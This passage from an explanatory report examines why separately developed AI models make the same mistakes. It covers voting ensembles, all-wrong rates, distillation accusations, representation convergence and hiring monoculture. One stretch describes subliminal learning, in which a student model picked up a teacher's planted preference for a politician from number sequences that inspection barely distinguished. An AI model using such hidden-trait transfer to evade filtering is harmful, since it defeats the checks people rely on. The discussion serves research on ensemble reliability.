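Some of these shared errors may reflect disagreement among annotators rather than mistakes by the models. If 51 annotators choose "neither" and 49 choose "contradicts", nine models that all answer "contradicts" count as making the same mistake. At least 80 of the 100 annotators chose the same answer on fewer than a fifth of the MNLI items. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, and on 22 of these, fewer than half the annotators chose the most common answer.

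But ambiguity cannot explain most of the result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. The figure was lowest of all on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

Kohli also estimates that shared difficulty explains only 7% of the shortfall on MNLI. Kohli measures difficulty in three broad levels, based on how much the human annotators disagreed, so items that are easy for people but hard for every model count as easy. The true share could therefore be much larger.

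Human annotators scored 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same measure, about twice as many as the models. But for each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pool of 100 and treated them as ten people's votes. Because this method doesn't follow individual annotators from item to item, it can't detect habits that particular people share. Careless annotators also raise the score, because their mistakes are unrelated to anyone else's. The comparison suggests that people's errors are more varied than the models', but it doesn't suggest that ten people would judge better than nine models.

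### When every model is wrong

A group that must output one of its members' answers is wrong whenever every member is wrong. The share of cases where this happens is the all-wrong rate, β. The group can therefore be right on at most 1 − β of cases, whether it votes or uses a router, a program that picks one model for each question. The most it can gain over its best member is the share of cases where the best member is wrong and some other member is right. Only a method that composes a new answer could exceed these limits.

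Groups often miss most of that gain. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the best of 15 models was right on 90.5% of questions. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so β was 1.6% and the group could have gained up to 7.9 points over the best model. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, 6.2 points below the best model.

A low all-wrong rate can also be meaningless. If one program flags every message and another passes every message, one of them is always right, so β is zero and the ceiling is 100%, but an official can't learn anything about a message from their outputs.

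Pairwise correlations do not determine β. Suppose models A, B and C each get two of four equally common cases wrong. Here are two ways their errors might fall:

| Case | Models that are wrong, first pattern | Models that are wrong, second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B |
| 2 | A | A, C |
| 3 | B | B, C |
| 4 | C | none |

In both patterns, every model errs on half the cases and every pair errs together on a quarter, the rate expected under independence, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. Yet β is 25% in the first pattern and zero in the second. A majority vote is wrong on 25% of cases in the first pattern and 75% in the second, even though the second has the higher ceiling.

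*When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, by Josef Chen, measured the all-wrong rate directly. Its largest test ran 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4, on competition mathematics problems.

| Test | Models | Questions | Best single model | Ceiling (1 − β) | Questions all models got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 (5.2%) |
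| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 |

Chen tested whether pairwise correlations could have predicted the mathematics result by fitting a statistical model in which each language model fails when its underlying score, which follows a bell curve, falls below a cutoff. The statistical model predicted that all the language models would be wrong together on 2.1% of questions when it used one average correlation for all pairs, and on 2.3% when it used a separate correlation for each pair. The actual rate was more than twice either prediction.

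A small class of questions that every model gets wrong would produce this gap. Suppose 5% of questions are of this kind, and each model errs independently on 10% of the rest. Two models are then both wrong on 6% of questions. Ten models are all wrong on 5%, and so are a hundred. A bell-curve model fitted to the pairs instead predicts that the share of questions every model gets wrong keeps falling toward zero as the group grows. The mathematics data fit the shared-question explanation, because the bell-curve prediction was accurate for pairs and became steadily worse for larger groups.

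The evidence is thin, however, because it rests on 17 questions. The 95% confidence interval for β runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Faulty answer keys are a particular concern, because the bell-curve model predicts seven or eight all-wrong questions out of 330, and about ten faulty keys would account for the whole excess. Faulty keys are less likely in the programming test, because Chen kept only problems whose published solution passed the grader. β was about three times the predicted rate in that test, but the result rests on just five problems.

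The zero for graduate science is partly due to the multiple-choice format. If 52 models guess among four options, at least one will almost certainly guess right. Chen removed the options from the same questions and had 18 models write their own answers, which a panel of five models graded. On the 79 questions with complete results, every model was wrong on ten, or 12.7%. That rate falls to 3.8% if one judge's approval is enough and rises to 24.1% if all five must approve.

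A verdict on a message is closer to the multiple-choice format, since "flag" and "pass" are the only options. The members of a large group will therefore seldom all be wrong, and the group's ceiling will look high. But it is hard to tell which member is right. Chen trained a router to choose among 15 models on a mix of easier exams, and it was right on 90.6% of new questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. Chen also had GPT-5-mini choose a model for each question from a description of the models' strengths, and it always chose the model that was best overall.

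### What a very large vote can achieve

A vote can have an error floor even if the models are never all wrong, because a majority can be wrong while a minority is right. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive the floor for models with equal error rates and bell-curve scores. As the group grows without limit, the error rate of its majority vote approaches:

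Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √r)

Here p is each model's error rate, r is the correlation between the models' underlying scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model errs on 10% of cases and r is 0.5, the floor is 3.5%. In Chen's mathematics test, r averaged 0.78. With that correlation and the same error rate, the floor is 7.3%, so an unlimited number of models would remove only about a quarter of the errors.

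A government could set a threshold other than a simple majority. It could flag a message when only two of nine models object if it considers missed messages worse, or require seven objections if it considers false alarms worse. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a similar bell-curve model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and finds that correlated errors can change which threshold is best. The best threshold depends separately on how correlated the votes are on harmful messages and on harmless ones, and these two correlations can differ. A threshold chosen by assuming independent votes may therefore be wrong even if the government has correctly weighed missed messages against false alarms.

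### Why accuracy matters as much as correlation

In a majority vote, weak models can overrule a strong one. Suppose three models err independently, one on 5% of messages and the other two on 20% each. The majority would be wrong on 5.6% of messages, so the strong model would do better alone. If all three erred on 5%, the majority would be wrong on 0.7%.

With real models, a majority vote often does worse than the group's best member. Chen compared the two for all 455 possible trios from a set of 15 models. On the difficult MMLU-Pro exam, the vote scored ten percentage points lower on average, and on the easier mix it scored two points lower.

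Combining models of unequal accuracy can still help if the weaker one gets less weight. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) finds that equal weights work best for models with nearly equal accuracy but different knowledge. On a set of digital forensics tasks, where two models differed widely in accuracy, combining them helped only when one of them had between a twelfth and a sixth of the total weight.

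Accuracy matters just as much when one model checks another, because the rate at which both are wrong is the product of their error rates plus a term for the correlation. For each dataset, Gorbett and colleagues identified the pair of models with the least correlated errors. On simple facts, that pair jointly accepted 4.9% of the false statements, while the best pair accepted 0.6%. On yes-or-no reading questions, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, whose extra errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

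The same arithmetic explains why pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation in that study but barely changed how often both models accepted a false statement. With logistic probes, that rate was slightly higher for cross-family pairs, partly because two of the five families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in cross-family pairs, which made those pairs look worse.

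Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the three families that had several models:

| Type of probe | Pairing | Expected from error rates alone | Added by correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

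Correlation accounts for only about half of the joint errors, so even a large drop in correlation removes at most about one percentage point. The one-point gain with mass-mean probes also disappeared when the researchers compared only models of similar size. These results come from probes of the models' internal activity and might be somewhat different for their written answers.

### Groups that do better

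Some groups gain from diversity, mostly when their members are about equally good. On MMLU-Pro questions, Chen compared three votes from the best model with one vote each from three different models, drawn from a set of six with similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 across the best model's repeated answers and 0.42 between different models. The mixed group was right more often in all 60 of Chen's splits of the data, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On mathematics problems, where the different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, the advantage was two points and could have been due to chance.

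*Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) reports a larger gain on legal questions. One model with three prompts reached 87.2%, while a vote of nine experts drawn from several model families reached 91.9%. The mixed group had three times as many votes and may have included better models, so diversity alone would probably add less than the 4.7-point difference.

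Tieman and Markou separate the two influences more carefully. They looked for a way to choose a diverse group without knowing which answers are right, and settled on file compression. A compression program shortens text by exploiting patterns in it, so if two responses have patterns in common, they compress better together than apart. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and xy is the two responses joined together, the distance between them is:

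(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they share nothing, they compress to 900 bytes together and the distance between them is 1. If they share enough structure to compress to 620 bytes together, the distance is 0.44. Length and the mix of characters also affect the distance, so Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each response, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distances that the shuffled ones could predict. The remainder reflects how the models order and structure their text.

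The study calculated the compression measure from 190,000 responses by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then compared it with the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated exams. Pairs of models that were further apart on the measure chose the same wrong answer less often. The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. With the compression measure held fixed, pairs whose responses differed more in meaning did not share fewer wrong answers.

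Tieman and Markou then scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and took the 200 most diverse. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by groups whose members were equally accurate. A third of the reduction came from one exam, Humanity's Last Exam, where wrong answers fell mostly because the diverse groups left more questions unanswered. Without that exam, the reduction is smaller in absolute terms but still about a tenth.

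| Correct answers per 100 questions | Groups chosen for diversity | Equally accurate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 65.5 | 65.4 |
| Majority vote (at least three of five agree) | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Most common answer | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| Best member | 84.7 | 84.4 |

Both kinds of vote were more accurate than the average member, and the groups chosen for diversity improved slightly more. But neither vote came close to the best member, even though Tieman and Markou identified that member on separate questions, as a buyer would have to. Choosing a diverse group improves a vote, but the best single model is still more accurate, at least when the members differ this much in accuracy.

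The gain also depended on the voting rule. When four of the five models had to agree, the chosen groups gave fewer wrong answers only because they answered fewer questions. If a screening service sent undecided messages to human reviewers, those reviewers would have more messages to check.

### Is a different developer enough?

A buyer who cannot measure diversity might gain little by choosing models from different companies. In Kohli's data, the errors of two models from the same family had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. The 0.44 figure is uncertain because there were only two same-family pairs, but correlations varied by far more than this gap among the different-family pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only 0.16 with Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The three most correlated pairs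 were all between models from different companies, and one of them paired the French company Mistral's model with DeepSeek's.

Kohli also kept only the best model from each of the seven families. This group was worth 1.93 votes on MNLI, less than the 2.09 of an average group of seven from the same nine models. The best models tended to fail on the same hard items, so choosing them lost some diversity.

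*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds the same with numerical estimates, where there are no answer options to share. Fifteen small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities, and errors were not detectably more alike within model families than between them. None of the 4,928 mixed teams did significantly better than the best team of one model's repeated answers, though some may have had an advantage too small for the test to detect.

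Gorbett and colleagues tested whether model family helps in picking the best pair. In four of five datasets, the best cross-family pair was at least as good as the best same-family pair. But there are many more cross-family pairs to choose from, and most of the advantage remained when the researchers assigned the family labels at random.

Choosing models from different developers therefore lowers the expected correlation between their errors a little, but it is almost no help in predicting the correlation for a particular pair. A government that wants models with different weaknesses would learn more by running the candidates on a few hundred of its own labeled messages and counting the messages they all get wrong. If it has no labels, it could compare the models' responses, as Tieman and Markou did, a rougher method that has so far worked on exam questions.

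## What makes separately developed models alike?

Buying from a different company reduces the expected overlap in errors only slightly, so models from different companies must have something in common. Whether a buyer can avoid the shared errors depends on their cause. If two models descend from the same weights, the government can choose a third that doesn't, but if both learned the same mistakes from the public web, almost any replacement will have learned them too.

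Spiro names three possible causes of the overlap among forecasting models (common training text, similar tuning and similar architecture) but tests none of them. Developers may also build on each other's weights or train on each other's outputs. Chinese developers all work under the same political rules, which a later section covers.

### Learning from the same text

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the web. If many web pages repeat a falsehood, or few cover a topic, models trained on the web may all end up with the same error or gap. Public training collections also overlap. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, for example, are both filtered selections from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Most commercial developers keep the makeup of their training data secret, so outsiders can't measure how much of it is shared.

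*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) argues that different model families make the same mistakes because they learned from the same web. In 12,000 answers about writing systems, models from four families all overstated and understated the same features, and the paper says the families have almost nothing else in common. This is weak evidence that the web is the cause, because the families also have similar architectures and tuning, and may have learned from each other's outputs.

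A better test changes the training text and keeps everything else the same. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) did this with models of 3.36 billion parameters, each trained on 60 billion tokens (words or parts of words). On a set of school science questions, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 73.65% and the one trained on DCLM scored 70.20%. But these accuracies don't show whether the models missed the same questions.

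Researchers have measured how much errors overlap in image classifiers, which are much smaller than foundation models and take much less compute to retrain. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared two networks with different designs that were trained on the same photographs. It also compared two networks with the same design, one trained on photographs and the other on versions of them in the style of paintings.

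The measure was error consistency, the extent to which two networks are both right or both wrong on the same images beyond what chance would produce. Across five test sets, it ranged from 0.56 to 0.74 for the pair with different designs and from 0.09 to 0.67 for the pair with different training images. Changing the training images lowered consistency more than changing the design on every test set, though on one the figures were close, at 0.67 and 0.71. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) also found that errors became less alike as training methods diverged, and least alike when the training data differed.

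*Trivial or impossible* (2021) found that error consistency stayed at about 0.7 whichever training choice the researchers changed. Even changing the architecture had about the same effect as letting the graphics chips introduce small random variations. The paper attributes this to the test images, most of which are either easy for every network or too hard for every network. Because the same inputs often mislead different models, a high overlap in errors isn't by itself evidence that the training data caused it.

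The image experiments show that data can matter more than design. But photographs and painted versions of them differ far more than two companies' collections of web pages probably do, so switching between language models is unlikely to bring as large a change.

Models might also become alike without training on the same documents. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) tracked how closely models' predictions followed simple statistics, such as how often a word follows the few words before it. Models with different designs, sizes and training sets went through the same phases during training. Models probably learn much the same patterns of language from any large collection of ordinary text. This might explain why two models misinterpret the same unusual sentence, but it wouldn't explain why they make the same factual error.

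### Starting from another developer's weights

Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Other developers can then train the model further, which costs far less than starting from scratch. The Tülu 3 models, for example, build on Meta's Llama 3.1. Any flaw in the original model that survives the extra training will appear in both models.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested how easily further training changes a model's habits. They used about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors to teach the raw version of a small Llama 3.1 model to follow instructions. They then added one new metaphor for each of five topics and asked for 100 metaphors per topic.

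The effect depended on which comparisons the model already tended to make. When the added example used the model's most common comparison for a topic, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers. When the example used the sixth most common comparison, the share was 1% to 12%. Implausible comparisons had no lasting effect. After an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. The researchers had to repeat an implausible metaphor about five to seven times before the model adopted it.

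A habit can therefore pass from the original model to models built from it, even if the second developer adds its own training. A handful of examples might remove the habit, but the developer would first have to know it was there. This evidence concerns preferences among metaphors, however, and factual errors may be easier or harder to change.

In the data from Kim and colleagues, text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3 appear to share a common ancestor, although they have no publicly stated link. They gave different wrong answers to only about four of the roughly 3,100 questions they both missed. Two Llama models known to be related, one of which adds vision to a text-only model, matched less closely, choosing the same wrong answer on 97% of their shared errors.

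Separate training on similar text is unlikely to produce such a close match. One model may be a lightly modified copy of the other, both may come from a third, or the leaderboard may have recorded one model's answers under both names, but the answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Common ancestry produces the closest matches, but it can't explain most of the overlap. Nearly all pairs on the same leaderboard agreed on errors more often than chance predicts, including many pairs from large companies that train their own models. A buyer should still ask about ancestry, because it is one of the few causes a supplier could simply disclose.

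### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The developer sends the teacher many prompts and trains the student on the answers, which doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. DeepSeek has done this openly with its own R1 model. In January 2025, it released smaller models made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers.

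A student model trained on a teacher model's answers can learn the teacher's mistakes, so two students of one teacher can fail together even if their developers have no contact. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of questions. Each student misses half of those and 5% of the rest, and within each group the students' errors are independent. Each student is then wrong on 9.5% of all questions, and both are wrong on 2.7%, about three times the 0.9% expected if they failed independently. When both have copied the teacher's mistake, they also give the same wrong answer.

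A student model can even pick up preferences that its training examples never mention, an effect called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, told a teacher model to love an animal, actor or politician, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained a student on 10,000 of these sequences, and a control student on numbers from a teacher without such instructions.

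With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the student whose teacher favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Yet in a check on another trait, a simple classifier could barely tell the two teachers' numbers apart. Inspecting or filtering the examples may therefore not reveal what a student will learn from them.

The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral, and some students became less likely to name their teacher's preferred animal. Teacher and student started from the same weights in every run, so the experiment doesn't show that a preference could pass this way from, say, Claude to Qwen. Ordinary distillation doesn't require shared starting weights, because the student copies the content of the answers.

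### Who has learned from whom?

American companies have accused Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Anthropic made a similar accusation in June against operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory.

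Three US security agencies followed in September with a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. CyberInsider reports that they also said the companies had targeted models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

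China's commerce ministry called the American distillation allegations groundless and argued that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese developers may not all rely on rivals' models. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the company barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models that year and accepted slower progress as a result.

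If the advisory is right, Qwen and DeepSeek may have been trained on the outputs of some of the same teacher models, and a government that switches from one to the other could be left with the mistakes both learned from them. But the accusers are commercial rivals and a rival government, and they have described how much data the Chinese companies took, not how it affected the companies' models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also points out that the disclosures don't measure how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation.

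Sixteen million exchanges could have an effect, since Fortier and colleagues taught a raw model to follow instructions with about a thousand examples. Researchers could test for one by checking whether the accused companies' models repeat Claude's wrong answers more often than equally accurate models from other companies do.

However, the alleged campaigns can't explain most of the agreement in the leaderboard studies. The advisory says they began by late 2024, so they may have affected some of the models studied. But it accuses only Chinese companies, and models from different American companies also share errors. Other distillation, or chatbot answers posted on the web, might have contributed to those shared errors.

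### Do models form the same internal picture of the world?

Before a language model answers, it converts the input into long lists of numbers called its internal representation. In 2024 researchers proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, whatever their design or training data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that they tested this by checking whether different models place the same items close together. If two screening models both represent satire much as they represent sincere incitement, they may well misjudge the same jokes.

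Later studies disagree about how far the convergence goes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it "overwhelming", but reports no consensus on what the models are converging toward. Size and number of layers alone can raise models' similarity scores, so *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reexamined the evidence with a correction for chance. The correction shuffles the pairing of items between two models, measures the similarity that remains, and counts only similarity above that level.

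*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that, after this correction, overall similarity largely stopped rising with model size. Larger models still agreed more about which items are closest to each other. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction may have removed the overall trend because it was applied to the highest score across many layers. Whether models converge overall is still an open question.

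Some similarity exists before models learn anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.864 between models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes this to their common architecture, but it used a measure that the chance correction affects. In trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

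Similar training text may also explain some of the likeness between models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four models clearly grouped related concepts together, but only one did so for true synonyms that looked different. Models that had converged on meaning should group the synonyms too, so the result fits better with models learning which words tend to appear together in similar collections of text.

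Models with few internal features in common can still make many of the same mistakes. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) counted how many features pairs of image classifiers had in common. Pairs with many common features generally made many of the same errors, but so did some pairs with few.

Language models' errors overlap even before the models write their answers. When Gorbett and colleagues judged claims using models' internal activity, the errors had a correlation of 0.28 between models, compared with 0.25 for the written answers. Similar representations might cause the shared errors, or the same training text might cause both the similar representations and the errors.

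### Why do different models write similar answers?

Models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, and the average score for each pair of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

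DeepSeek-V3's responses had a similarity score of 0.82 with those of one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In descriptions of a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest that the developers may have used similar data or text written by other models, but they say the causes are unclear.

These scores are weaker evidence that models are alike than they seem. Answers to unrelated requests typically score about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will have a lot in common, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even if they express different ideas, which is close to the bottom of the range of scores between models.

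Some excess similarity remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, while answers in the original study did so two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they do so now, so the models' metaphors may be no less varied than people's.

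Metaphors aren't correct or incorrect, so these results are only indirect evidence about shared errors. Given Tieman and Markou's exam results, a government can't assume that two models will misjudge different messages just because they express different opinions or tend to use different metaphors.

### Similar tuning and the same exams

After initial training on text, most developers turn a model into an assistant in similar ways. They train it on example answers, then reward it for answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks. If different companies reward the same style or the same degree of caution, their models could become more alike.

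To find the stage at which answers become repetitive, Fortier and colleagues measured how similar a model's answers to the same request were after each stage of tuning. They used models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. The answers were already very similar after training on examples, and the later stages made them only a little more similar. Models that had not been tuned also tended to repeat certain answers when the prompt contained a few examples to follow.

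At least for metaphors, tuning seems to bring out and strengthen preferences the model already had. A preliminary analysis found that the frequency of phrases in the training text could not by itself predict these preferences. The study compared answers from the same model, so it doesn't show how much tuning contributes to similarity between different companies' models.

Shared benchmarks could also make models alike. Developers test their models on many of the same public benchmarks and have an incentive to keep the changes that raise their scores. They may therefore correct the same weaknesses and overlook the same others. If benchmark questions leak into the training text, models could also learn the same faulty answers. The leaderboard studies can't isolate the effect of shared benchmarks because they use such benchmarks to measure similarity.

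An exam can also make models look more alike than they are. On the Amharic proverbs in *ADAGE*, where models did little better than chance, an average of just over half of the wrong answers to each question were the same option. Ten models guessing at random among three wrong options would average almost as much, at 49%, though *ADAGE* interprets the overlap as a sign of shared weaknesses.

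## Do the same people get misjudged by every model?

An average error rate doesn't show who is misjudged. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, give the example of three companies that each wrongly reject two of the same ten excellent candidates, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers, but if no candidate is rejected more than once, all ten still get at least two offers.

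Correlated errors also make a second opinion less useful to anyone the first system has misjudged, because the second system is more likely to misjudge them too. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven AI systems assessed 32 difficult cases from real patients, and all seven failed on 11 of them, usually in the same way. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the second fracture. These were edge cases, so the share of cases that all seven fail would probably be much lower among ordinary patients.

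### How a more accurate tool can make decisions worse

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop that everyone has planted. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even if nothing unusual happens. In its model, two firms hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate.

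Suppose there are two equally good candidates and one weak one. Each firm's own evaluation puts the weak candidate first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%, independently of the other firm's. The shared algorithm never puts the weak candidate first, but puts them second 56% of the time and last 44%. A firm's chance of hiring the weak candidate is then:

| | Other firm uses its own evaluation | Other firm uses the shared algorithm |
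|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluation | 26% | 30% |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 11% | 28% |

Each firm does better with the shared algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both adopt it, each firm's risk rises from 26% to 28%. The firm that hires second then gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second, instead of a fresh evaluation of the remaining candidates.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the ranking errors, firms can lower overall welfare by switching from their own evaluations to a more accurate shared algorithm. Such an algorithm exists however accurate the firms' own evaluations are, but the loss disappears if the shared algorithm is accurate enough. The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on it in a related hiring model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

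### People whom every system fails

Those results are about how well employers choose, while *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) is about the people they judge. It introduced the term outcome homogenization for the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. Its measure is the ratio Bishop used for programs, the actual rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if failures were independent.

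They also proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts more outcome homogenization when systems share components such as training data or a foundation model. To test the effect of shared data, they trained small models to predict different facts about the same people, such as whether each person had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate records from the same source. The two groups of models were almost equally accurate, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

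The results for shared foundation models were mixed. On photographs of celebrities, models built on a shared foundation model called CLIP failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch all learned quirks of one photo collection, while CLIP had learned from a much broader set of images.

### Commercial systems from 2020 to 2022

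Toups and colleagues looked for the same pattern in nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu. Three systems recognized emotions in faces, three recognized spoken commands, and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. The table shows four of the study's eleven datasets, and its last column is the product of the three systems' error rates.

| Dataset | Task | Best system wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent |
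|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB | Emotions in faces | 28.3% | 15.2% | 3.8% |
| DIGIT | Spoken commands | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| YELP | Positive or negative text | 4.3% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| WAIMAI | Positive or negative text | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

In these datasets, about half or more of the cases that the best system got wrong were also misjudged by the other two. Someone who switched systems after such an error would often have got another wrong answer.

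Updates to the systems did little to fix the cases that all three got wrong. When a system improved, only about 10% of the errors it corrected were on these cases, although they made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. One likely reason is that cases the competitors get right are usually easier, and so easier to fix. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system corrected 78 of these shared errors on WAIMAI but made 78 new ones.

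Difficulty explains only part of the overlap. All three systems sometimes misread the same face even when human annotators agreed on its expression. Human experts share errors too. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' judgments overlapped even more than two models' did. But the models failed together most often on the darkest skin, 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On the lightest skin, the rate was 1.5 points lower than expected for independent errors. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

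The figures are out of date and come from specialized classifiers, so they can't tell us how often today's language models fail the same person.

### Job applicants whom every employer rejects

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of a system that employers actually used, though its data also end in 2022. It covers 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics' models compared their play with that of people already doing the job. The models rejected about 42% of applications.

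Among people who applied for four positions, 10% failed the screening for all four. If rejections were independent, about 3% would have, given the overall rejection rate. Among those who applied for ten, 4% failed every time, compared with about one in 6,000 under independence. However, only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 20 people. People who find a job also tend to stop applying, which leaves more rejected applicants among those who apply many times.

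Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52. They then simulated each applicant applying to a random selection of positions that the applicant might plausibly have considered. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing them all below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had judged independently.

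It is harder to tell how much of this overlap the algorithms cause. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and the companies' rejections were close to independent. But the researchers designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, which gave the companies little reason to agree. Real applicants differ in ability, so even unrelated employers would often reject the same ones. The pymetrics data contain no separate measure of ability. Pymetrics also reuses each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant at many employers.

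All the pymetrics models came from one vendor. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which firms choose among 20 language models from five companies. Every firm ranks the same résumés for the same job and interviews the top quarter. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants get no interview anywhere. That is far below the 75% who would get none if every firm used the same model and so interviewed the same people, but far above the roughly 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the firms' decisions were independent.

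Some of that 20% reflects agreement about who fits the job rather than error. An applicant with no relevant experience ought to be near the bottom of every list. The 0.3% comes from firms that choose at random, so it isn't a sensible target. The simulation doesn't show how many of the excluded applicants were well qualified.

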